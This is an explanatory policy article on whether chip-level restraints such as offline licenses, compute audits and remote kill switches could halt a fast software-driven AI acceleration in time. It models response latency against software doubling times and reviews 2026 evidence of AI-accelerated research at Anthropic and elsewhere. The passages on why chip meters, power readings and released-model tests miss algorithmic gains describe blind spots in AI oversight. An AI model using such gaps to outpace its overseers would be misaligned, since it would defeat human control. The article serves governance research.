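# Could chip-level restraints act in time against fast, software-driven AI progress?

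## What chip-level restraints are and where delay arises

Chip-level restraints limit AI development through the processors it runs on. A government might require a license that each chip needs to keep working, send auditors to check what a developer has done with its computing power, or order an operator to switch its chips off. All of these take time, and there could be little of it if AI systems take over AI research. Suppose automated research made AI software four times better within a month, using chips already in data centers. For a restraint to act in time, a license would have to run out, an audit fall due or a switch-off order take effect within that month.

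### Chips, algorithms and effective compute

An AI chip is a processor that carries out huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time, which is most of the work of training and running a large AI model. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the policy literature often uses Nvidia's H100 GPU as a standard for comparison. A data center houses, powers and cools thousands of these chips and links them so that they can work on one job. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a leading developer uses to train a system. Yet high-end data center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. Unlike algorithms and data, which can be copied freely, these chips are scarce physical objects, so a seller or a state can keep them from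 a buyer.

An algorithmic gain is a better way to build or run a model, so that it reaches the same capability with less computing. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cataloged 36 used in two well-documented open models. They include the transformer, the network design behind most language models, and FlashAttention, which gets a mathematically identical result faster. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that such gains cut the training compute needed to reach a given capability about sixfold each year. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote on December 4, 2026 that much of the recent jump in capability came from better algorithms using the same amount of computing or less, as the Taiwanese daily Liberty Times reported in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

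Effective compute puts chips and software on one scale. It is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it:

effective compute = physical computing power × software efficiency

A company with 1,000 chips that doubles the efficiency of its software can do the work of 2,000 chips running the old software, without any new chips. Using one multiplier for training runs of every size is a simplification, because many innovations help more in large runs than in small ones, as Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In Davidson's hypothetical example, one technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25.

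Software gains multiply the effective compute of a developer's chips. After a fourfold gain, shutting down half of the chips still leaves the developer with twice its original effective compute. An authority would have to shut down three quarters of them to return the developer to its starting point. The improved software is a set of files, so it remains available after the halt and will run equally well on later chips. A halt that comes after the gain is therefore much less effective than one that interrupts it.

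### Licenses, audits and switch-off orders

An offline license is a signed file that lets one chip do a set amount of work. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a design in which the file identifies the chip, includes a number that prevents reuse, and sets how many clock cycles (the basic ticks of a processor) the chip may run. A regulator would be the authorizer, whose cryptographic signature makes the license valid. The chip counts down as it works. At zero it halts until it receives another license, though in some versions it slows down instead. The license is "offline" because the chip needs no live connection to the authorizer. An owner can request licenses by email and load them onto machines cut off from the internet.

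This makes the license a kind of deadman's switch, a device that stops a machine when approval fails to arrive. A regulator can stop the chips by not signing new licenses. The drawback is that a chip with a fresh license keeps working until it has used up its allowance.

An audit checks how a developer has used its chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company keep a database of all its computing, measured in GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour), recording the type of work, the user, the chip and the model. Auditors could then see how much computing went into making AI more capable and how much into other uses, such as serving customers. An audit does not stop any work by itself, but a regulator can make passing one a condition for continuing. Barnett describes computing budgets that a regulator renews at regular intervals, or only after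 an audit has confirmed that none of the last budget went to prohibited work.

Remote disablement, popularly called a "kill switch", means stopping chips by sending an order to them or to whoever operates them. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares it with the emergency shutdown systems of refineries and chemical plants, which halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. A bipartisan bill in the US Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security order the throttling or full shutdown of AI models that cost $100 million or more to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day (James, 2026, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*). The bill is aimed at models, but an operator who obeys such an order has to stop the work on the chips that run them.

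A chip that needs a license to run stops if the license doesn't arrive, but a chip keeps running if a switch-off order fails to reach it.

### Origins in export control

Two reports from January 2024 brought these ideas into policy debate. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips*, and Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND surveyed similar mechanisms. Petrie credits both reports with proposing offline licensing.

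Their immediate concern was smuggling. The US Commerce Department had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but it could not reliably track where a chip went after export. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a later CNAS working paper (2024), describes a case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. In October 2023 the department asked industry for hardware features that could limit the training of dangerous models, and suggested that it might exempt chips with such features from the controls. A license that a smuggler could not renew was an obvious candidate. CNAS called export enforcement an especially promising near-term use, and listed international agreements and rules on large training runs among later uses.

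That history matters for timing because an anti-smuggling device can be slow, while an emergency brake has to act quickly. A smuggled chip that stops working months after crossing the border has still lost much of its value to the buyer. Petrie had already considered emergencies, noting that regulators could stop renewing licenses if somebody discovered dangerous capabilities. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), posted on the website of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is more ambitious. It calls for a processor on the device that checks each computation against rules and can't be bypassed without ruining the chip. Decision-makers must also be able to change the rules without altering the hardware. By April 2026, the field had broadened enough for Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, to sort 20 mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement.

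### The stages of a response

Response latency is the time from the start of a dangerous acceleration to the moment the chips involved stop the restricted work. It is a sum of stages:

| Stage | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Noticing | Somebody sees a sign that progress has sped up |
| Assessing | Specialists judge whether the speed-up is real and how dangerous it is |
| Deciding | A person or body with the authority to do so chooses a halt |
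| Delivering | The order reaches the chips or their operators, or the authorizer withholds the next license |
| Halting | The chips stop, at once or when their current allowance runs out |
| Confirming | Inspectors or instruments establish that the chips really have stopped |

The total delay includes the time needed to confirm that the chips have stopped, even though in principle the delay ends when they stop. A halt that has missed a tenth of the chips is incomplete, and someone has to check to find that out.

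Chip-level restraints may not shorten the time people need to notice rapid AI progress, assess it and decide how to respond. The best early signs of such progress are inside the AI companies. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates its computing power. The company acknowledges that outsiders cannot currently see what happens inside AI labs.

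Visible signs still need interpreting, including pretraining loss, a candidate sign that measures how well a model predicts text after the first phase of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this loss does not depend on the later phase, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. If progress sped up in that phase alone, the loss curve could still look normal.

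Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it still unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. If officials have to settle these questions during an emergency, the response will take longer.

The choice of restraint matters most for delivering and halting. Withholding a license takes no time, but the chip can keep running until it uses up what it has already been granted. An order can stop a chip soon after it arrives, but it has to get there, and the operator or the chip has to carry it out. Audits mainly affect the first and last steps, noticing the acceleration and confirming the halt. If auditors come every three months, an acceleration that starts the day after a visit can go unnoticed for nearly three months.

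In the opening example, software improves fourfold in a month, so it doubles about every two weeks. A response that takes two weeks in total would meet software twice as good as at the start, and one that takes six weeks would come after the full fourfold gain. A switch that works in one second helps little if noticing and deciding have already taken five of those six weeks. Adding up the delays from each stage overstates the total when stages overlap, as when a license expires while officials are still arguing, or when a rule fixed in advance replaces some of the stages.

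### Installation time

All this assumes that the restraint is already on the chips. Installation time, the time needed to put it on enough chips to matter, is a separate delay on a different timescale.

Petrie's estimates are among the shortest. Offline licensing could be added by updating firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. A proof of concept might take three months and a sturdier version six, and in the best case the update could reach both new chips and chips already sold within 12 months. That version would remain open to physical attacks, and better-protected chips would take two to four years. CNAS estimated that engineering adequate hardware security would take 18 months to four years. Ansari adds about four years for such chips to spread widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. O'Gara and colleagues note that manufacturers keep producing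 chips without the mechanisms in the meantime, so the stock of harder-to-govern chips grows.

People may disagree about the speed of chip-level restraints because they have different quantities in mind. Someone who calls the restraints slow may mean the years of engineering they require, while someone who calls them fast may mean the time needed to trigger an installed mechanism. CNAS distinguished the two when it wrote that the mechanisms would allow rapid and flexible responses "once installed". That speed applies only to the device, and people still have to notice, assess and decide before anyone uses it. Chips that lack the device when an acceleration begins can be stopped only through the people who run them, however fast the mechanism is.

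### Why software is the hard case

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes three ways AI can speed up its own progress: by writing better AI software, by designing better chips, and by building more chips with robots. Each involves a delay. New factories take years to build. Putting a better chip design into production and making a stock of the new chips takes many months. For software, the main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months. Improving an already trained model takes much less time.

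When AI progress depends on new chips, governments therefore have time to act and activity they can monitor. The supply chain runs through a few companies, chiefly TSMC for manufacturing, Nvidia for design and ASML for chipmaking machines, and most of them are in countries allied with the United States. Governments can also watch shipments across borders and the power supplied to new data centers.

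There is no such pause in the software-only feedback loop, in which improved AI systems go on to improve AI software further while the stock of chips stays fixed, because no chips have to leave a factory or cross a border. Electricity use is also a poor signal. Ansari notes that power readings alone are not enough to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation, and the chips may be no busier during the acceleration than they were before it. How fast the loop could run is disputed, but it could begin without any of the physical events that export controls and chip registries track.

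Restricting chips can still slow algorithmic progress somewhat, because researchers, human or automated, have to run experiments. Barnett tried to measure this effect by asking which of 36 algorithmic innovations researchers could have developed under strict computing limits. About half would have been possible on hardware no more powerful than eight H100s, and a quarter used a negligible number of operations. Barnett concludes that caps on computing alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

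The count probably understates the hardware the work required, since it leaves out failed experiments and much of the later testing at scale. The hardware used to develop a typical innovation has also a little more than doubled each year, and on that trend it would reach around 1,000 H100s by 2028. Stopping the large clusters could therefore set back an automated research effort considerably, though the effort could still continue part of its work on a few hundred chips that escaped the halt.

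## How fast software-only progress could become

In the software-only feedback loop, AI systems take over the research that people at AI companies do now. They propose changes to a training method, write the code, run experiments on the company's chips and keep the changes that work. The resulting model is more capable or needs less compute to run, so the company can do more research on the same chips to improve the next model. If each round goes faster than the last, this becomes a "software intelligence explosion", the subject of Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025).

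Better AI software supplies more research labor, which can improve the software further. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the one before. Doublings come faster over time only if the supply of research labor grows faster than the work each one requires.

### The simplest model

Suppose that the number of chips stays the same and that research effort is proportional to the level of the software, so that software twice as good does twice as much research in a day. The returns to software research, r, are how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If S is software efficiency and E is all the research effort so far, then

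S ∝ E^r, and effort per day ∝ S

To double S, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). With r = 1.2 that factor is 1.78, so every doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the one before it. By then, however, the software is twice as good and gets through twice as much work in a day. The next doubling therefore takes 1.78 ÷ 2, or about 0.89, times as long as the last. In general,

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

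When r is 1, the work and the labor grow at the same rate, so the doubling time stays constant. Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. At r = 0.8, for example, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the one before.

If the first doubling of software efficiency takes 30 days and r = 1.2, the next three take about 27, 24 and 21 days, and the seventh takes 15. The infinite series of doublings adds up to 30 ÷ (1 − 0.89), or about 275 days, so in theory software efficiency becomes infinite in about nine months. With r = 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the seventh takes 85 days. Small differences in r around 1 therefore determine whether progress accelerates or slows down.

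Software efficiency cannot improve forever, because there is a limit to what any chip can do. No program will give a pocket calculator the abilities of a human expert. The simplest model leaves out both this limit and the experiments that research needs.

### Forethought's simulation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, adds a ceiling and puts numbers on the rest. The simulation begins when a company has fully automated its AI research. Davidson and Houlden take this to mean that, for every human researcher, the company can run 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company's stock of chips then stays constant, and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe. A computer draws values for four quantities at random, many times over, from these ranges:

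| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress, compared with 2020–2024 | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labor, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last quantity makes a large difference to timing. It is the number of times the pace of progress doubles if the amount of research labor suddenly doubles. The simplest model sets p at 1, so twice the labor means twice the pace. Davidson and Houlden's median is 0.3, because researchers working side by side duplicate each other's efforts and because labor is only part of what research needs. Twice the labor then raises the pace by only 23%. The rule for doubling times becomes

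time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

With r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, each doubling takes about 0.97 times as long as the last, instead of 0.89. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the infinite series of doublings now takes about 880 days in total. The value of r still determines whether progress accelerates, but it accelerates much more gradually.

In the simulation, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the ceiling, where progress stops. Starting from 1.2, r drops below 1 about a sixth of the way to the ceiling, and progress slows from that point on. In the median case, then, most of the speed comes from the initial jump when AI systems replace the human researchers, and the compounding adds relatively little. A jump gives governments less warning than a gradual build-up.

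Davidson and Houlden report their results in years of progress, where one year means a tenfold increase in effective compute, roughly the recent annual pace from chips and software together. Three years of progress is therefore a 1,000-fold increase. OpenAI took about three years to get from GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text, to ChatGPT.

| Progress from software alone | Within one year | Within four months |
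|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

These probabilities apply only once a company has fully automated its AI research. They are not estimates of whether or when that will happen.

### What "weeks" would require

Whether software alone could produce a given gain in AI within weeks depends on the size of the gain. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so matching three years of overall progress through software alone would take six years at software's recent pace. Doing it in one year would require software to improve six times as fast on average. Doing it in four months would require 18 times the recent pace, and doing it in one month would require 72 times.

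The top of the range for the initial speed-up is 32, so a thousandfold gain in a month would also need strong compounding. The returns r would have to start far above 1 and stay there, which requires software to be far from its limits. Experiments would need enough computing power throughout. Either training runs for leading models would have to shrink from three months to days, or nearly all the gains would have to come from improving existing models. The company would also have to let the process run without pausing to check the results.

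A fourfold gain in a month is much easier to reach. It requires about 14 times the recent pace, which is above the median initial speed-up of 8 but well within the range, and it doesn't depend on compounding.

Older forecasts allowed for even faster progress. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom found it plausible that AI could go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks. Forethought describes its own forecast as more conservative.

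### How solid the numbers are

The estimate of r shows how much these forecasts depend on judgment. Davidson and Houlden start from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They double this to 2.8 because better training also makes models more capable, then raise it to 4 to account for techniques applied after the main training run. They lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would no longer grow, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find new methods just by moving to larger machines. A last reduction, to 1.2, reflects that improvements become harder to find over time. Each step is reasonable, but leaving out the adjustment for techniques applied after training would put the result below 1, which means progress would slow down.

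The estimate of the initial speed-up has a similar basis. One of its main inputs is a survey of five AI researchers, whose estimates of the speed-up in overall progress ranged from 2 to 20 times. Davidson and Houlden write that the exact numbers "are obviously not to be trusted".

AI capability also has no scale on which each point means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same change in temperature. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that without such a scale, nobody can properly say AI is improving exponentially or has taken a big leap. Effective compute partly avoids the problem, because the operations saved can be counted. But the next thousandfold gain in effective compute may add much more or much less dangerous capability than the last one did.

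The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, based its widely read scenario *AI 2027* less on estimates of r and more on how long human researchers would need to build superhuman AI without AI assistance. Forethought gives a probability of roughly 20% to an intelligence explosion faster than the median forecast behind that scenario. The AI Futures Project has since replaced its earlier models with a single one, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), which predicts when AI will reach milestones including the full automation of coding and superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The new model puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier models did, in large part because the group now expects AI to speed up research less before that point.

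A later start gives governments more time to install chip-level restraints, but it doesn't by itself slow progress after the start, when a restraint has to act. Even after the revision, three of the group's forecasters call slowing fundamental advances in capability "extremely necessary and urgent" in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026).

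### Could research run short of computing power?

The main objection to all these models is that research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. If a company gets 900 times as much research labor but no more chips, its AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who cataloged algorithmic innovations) doubted that a software intelligence explosion would get past a single tenfold gain, whereas Forethought expects at least several such gains.

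Economists describe this disagreement with the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one input can replace another. Davidson and Houlden set it at 1 and call this an important assumption. With labor and computing equally important, an elasticity of 1 means that

research input = √(labor × computing)

so 900 times the labor gives 30 times the research input on the same chips. (Allowing for researchers who duplicate each other's work, Davidson and Houlden get a speed-up of about 15 from this method.) Now suppose that the elasticity is 0.5 instead. The formula becomes

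research input = 2 ÷ (1/labor + 1/computing)

and 900 times the labor gives slightly less than twice the research input. Even unlimited labor could never do more than double it. At that elasticity, progress would get a modest push from automation and then stall, because making the AI researchers better would hardly help.

Forethought replies that with better algorithms, experiments and training runs need less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. It adds that AI researchers could get more out of each experiment by choosing it well, running it at a smaller scale and making fewer mistakes. And when the group behind *AI 2027* asked human researchers how they would manage with a tenth of their computing power, the researchers expected their progress to slow by only 40%. From this answer and some further assumptions, the group derived an initial speed-up of about 21 times.

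The survey answer is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody has worked under the conditions in question. A lab with 900 times the labor would have about a 900th of the computing power per unit of labor, which is nearly three tenfold cuts in a row. The argument from experiments needing less computing power also has a gap. Davidson and Houlden themselves suspect that the most useful experiments are about as large as the training run of a leading model. If so, a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of them, however good the software gets.

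A related objection is that some apparent progress in algorithms may come from growth in computing, because many innovations help more in large training runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* contrasts multi-query attention, which saves no computing in training, with the transformer, which cuts the computing needed by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* summarizes research that attributes 91% of the gains in training efficiency at the scale of 2025's leading runs to two innovations: the switch to transformers from an older network design, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both help more at larger scale, so these gains would have been far smaller if computing power had stood still.

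Davidson accepts the objection but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs don't grow that much in between. In one of Davidson's invented examples, a company triples its training compute in a year and finds that its new algorithms are about 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones, but only 2.5 times as efficient when tested at the old scale. Measured in doublings, that is about a quarter less progress, and taking a quarter off an r of 1.2 gives 0.9. Davidson and Houlden had already lowered r to allow for fixed hardware, so applying the whole cut on top of that would count the effect twice. Still, their median estimate of r is so close to 1 that even a small correction matters. Davidson wants AI companies to publish measurements of new algorithms at the old scale, which would do much to settle the question.

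A shortage of chips doesn't rule out rapid progress in software. Export controls limited the Chinese company DeepSeek's access to advanced chips, yet it produced a leading model, DeepSeek-V3, with a final training run of 2.8 million GPU-hours. But DeepSeek could build on methods that others had developed with more computing power, so this case can't show how far software would advance with no new chips at all.

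### What companies have measured so far

Estimates of the normal pace of software progress differ by more than a factor of three, depending on what they count. Epoch AI put many models and benchmarks on one scale to compare models that had never taken the same tests. It then used data on training compute to separate the effect of better software from that of larger training runs, and estimated a sixfold yearly gain from software. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks only at the model that had reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far, and gets much higher figures.

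| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Software doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| First phase of training only, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 230 days |
| Leading models on many benchmarks (Epoch AI) | about 6× | 141 days |
| Cheapest model at each level, 2023–2025, low estimate (MIRI) | 16× | 91 days |
| Cheapest model at each level, 2023–2025, high estimate (MIRI) | 60× | 62 days |

Catching up is easier than leading, because latecomers know that a capability is possible and can often copy others' methods. The sixfold figure is therefore the better guide to progress at the frontier. The pace also varies by field. Forethought cites doubling times in training efficiency that range from 25 days for the video game *Dota* to 16 months for image recognition, though the *Dota* figure comes from a rough analysis of a short period.

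All of these estimates describe research that people mostly did themselves. During 2026, companies began to report how much AI was changing the pace, and their accounts don't agree. In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant speed-up in the company's own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. At the end of November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, named recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

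The two statements are less contradictory than they sound. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, not AI that does the research alone. Such help can be important without speeding up overall progress, for example if it only offsets the growing difficulty of finding new improvements.

The clearest evidence of an actual speed-up comes from Anthropic. Staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the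 figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors.

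METR's finding also bears on the dispute over experiments. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have multiplied research labor by much more. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so Cotra calculates that algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding algorithms takes experiments as well as labor, so if the two matter equally, labor must rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because researchers have already used up the easy improvements. Anthropic's staff say informally that they get about 12 times as much done.

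The match gives some support to models that set the elasticity at 1, although self-reports of productivity are unreliable. Ten times the labor has only about doubled the pace of progress, even at a company whose stock of chips was still growing.

The faster pace could have other causes. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd doubted that an earlier jump in Anthropic's results meant a feedback loop had begun. The company might simply have been catching up with its rivals, or it might have trained an unusually large model, which brings gains forward but can't be repeated every few months. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability but traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new type of model can speed up progress for a while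 without AI doing any of the research. METR's evidence on training compute makes larger models a less likely explanation for the past year's pace, but it doesn't rule out the other explanations.

OpenAI's data point to an even sharper change. The company published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models on its own computer code, and this loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The sevenfold figure is not a measure of software progress, because loss also falls when a company uses more chips or better data. Loss can also miss software progress. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*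 (Lorica, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist expects that a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its progress had taken little computing. It had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to the forum user backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Because the disclosure covers only most of the models, the very largest may have used more. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, who has access to the internal data, also forecast that progress could speed up further as AI takes on more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. The published figures don't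 show how much of the past gain came from AI researchers rather than human ones.

### Three reference speeds

Nobody has yet observed the loop with the stock of chips held fixed, so there is no measured speed to compare with a government's response. Three assumed speeds can stand in for it:

- **141 days.** Software efficiency doubles every 141 days, which is Epoch AI's sixfold gain per year.
- **30 days.** Software efficiency doubles every 30 days, nearly five times as fast.
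- **7 days.** Software efficiency doubles every 7 days, about 20 times as fast.

The 30-day and 7-day speeds are test cases for restraints, not forecasts, but they lie within the range that the models cover. Davidson and Houlden's thousandfold gain requires an average doubling time of about 37 days if it takes a year, and about 12 days if it takes four months. The company furthest ahead may already be progressing faster than the 141-day speed. If Anthropic's algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before, as Cotra calculates, and if the earlier pace was close to Epoch AI's average, their doubling time is now 47 to 70 days.

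Growth during a delay follows from the doubling time. If the response latency is L days and the software doubling time is d days, then by the time the chips stop, software efficiency has grown by a factor of

2^(L/d)

| Delay | Doubling every 141 days | Doubling every 30 days | Doubling every 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.005× | 1.02× | 1.10× |
| 7 days | 1.04× | 1.18× | 2× |
| 30 days | 1.16× | 2× | about 20× |
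| 90 days | 1.56× | 8× | about 7,400× |

At the present pace, if a government takes three months to respond, software will by then be about one and a half times as good as when the acceleration began. If software doubles every week, the government has to respond within about four days to keep the improvement to the same size.

The formula assumes that the doubling time stays constant during the delay, so it understates growth if r is above 1. Starting from a 30-day doubling time, software grows about 11-fold in 90 days in the simplest model with r = 1.2, compared with eightfold under the formula. With Davidson and Houlden's median value for p, it grows 8.6-fold. Over a few months, the starting speed therefore matters more than the acceleration, unless r is far above their median for r.

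## Noticing an acceleration through signals, reports and audits

A meter on a chip counts operations. Suppose a company uses 10^25 operations a month for training, and its researchers then find a method that achieves the same results with a quarter of the operations. If the company keeps its chips just as busy the next month, the meter shows 10^25 again, although the company's effective compute has quadrupled. More accurate or more frequent readings would not reveal the gain, because the chips have performed the same number of operations.

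The chips' count of operations is still useful alongside test scores, because measuring an algorithmic gain requires both. The scores come from the developer, which tests its models before anyone outside can use them. At Anthropic, METR could rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up only because the company had shown it both compute figures and test results.

Dean and Larsen propose keeping records of which jobs ran on which chips. Such records would show a company moving chips from serving customers to research, but they would look much the same as before if the feedback loop ran on chips already used for research.

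### Early signs inside AI companies

The earliest signs are in measurements that companies make for their own use. Anthropic is the best-documented case:

| Sign | What Anthropic measures | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Scores of released and unreleased models on a common index | Scores in the safety document that comes with a new model |
| Results per unit of computing | Training compute in each area of work, and how well training runs turn out | Very little |
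| AI's share of research | Code output, AI usage and staff surveys | Occasional figures |

METR's list of what Anthropic let it examine includes the company's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work and forecasts of how a future model would score (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

Outsiders who see only released models can miss an acceleration. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) points out that in August 2026, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up, while Anthropic's own tests showed a new and steeper trend. Mowshowitz argues that the public models fit a pattern of one sudden jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that the data no longer fit this pattern once the unreleased models are included. Anthropic's tests have limits too. According to a blog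 post on Anthropic's half-yearly safety report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, so models score so close to the maximum that further improvement hardly registers.

Measures of AI's share of research are available sooner but are harder to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), writing at METR in July, concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. This conclusion assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree. This evidence was public four months before METR published its own estimate, but it was inconclusive.

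Staff surveys have similar problems. In May, METR (2026) criticized the survey behind Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on other evidence and asked for more early-warning indicators.

Trends also take time to show. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing 1.9 times as fast as before used about a year of scores, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. A bigger acceleration would be noticeable sooner. If software began to double every seven days instead of every 141, it would improve fourfold in two weeks instead of by 7%. But somebody would have to test it during those two weeks and recognize that the result was more than a lucky training run.

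Even good data can leave it unclear whether AI progress has passed a set threshold. Anthropic's safety policy sets one at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, if automation is a plausible cause. In August the company said in a public document that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 for one indicator from the private figures. By early November, Anthropic had stated in a filing for a share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thought it already had.

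METR reached a more cautious version of that view in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A threshold set at a factor of two is of little use for timing a response if specialists with access to the data can't agree whether it has been crossed.

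### Who outside the company can look

In an August report for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Fist and colleagues want companies to publish how they divide computing between experiments designed by people and by AI, how often people step in, and how far internal models are ahead of released ones. They would keep this voluntary and reserve legal mandates for risk management, incident reports and similar matters. They also want Congress to give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year and let it post staff inside the companies. Posting staff would do more to help the government notice an acceleration in time, since companies that publish voluntarily can stop when the figures become alarming or commercially valuable.

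Something like this has begun privately. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports Anthropic's October 15 announcement that it had started giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and desks. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. The evaluators could in principle notice a change within days, because they don't have to wait for a written report.

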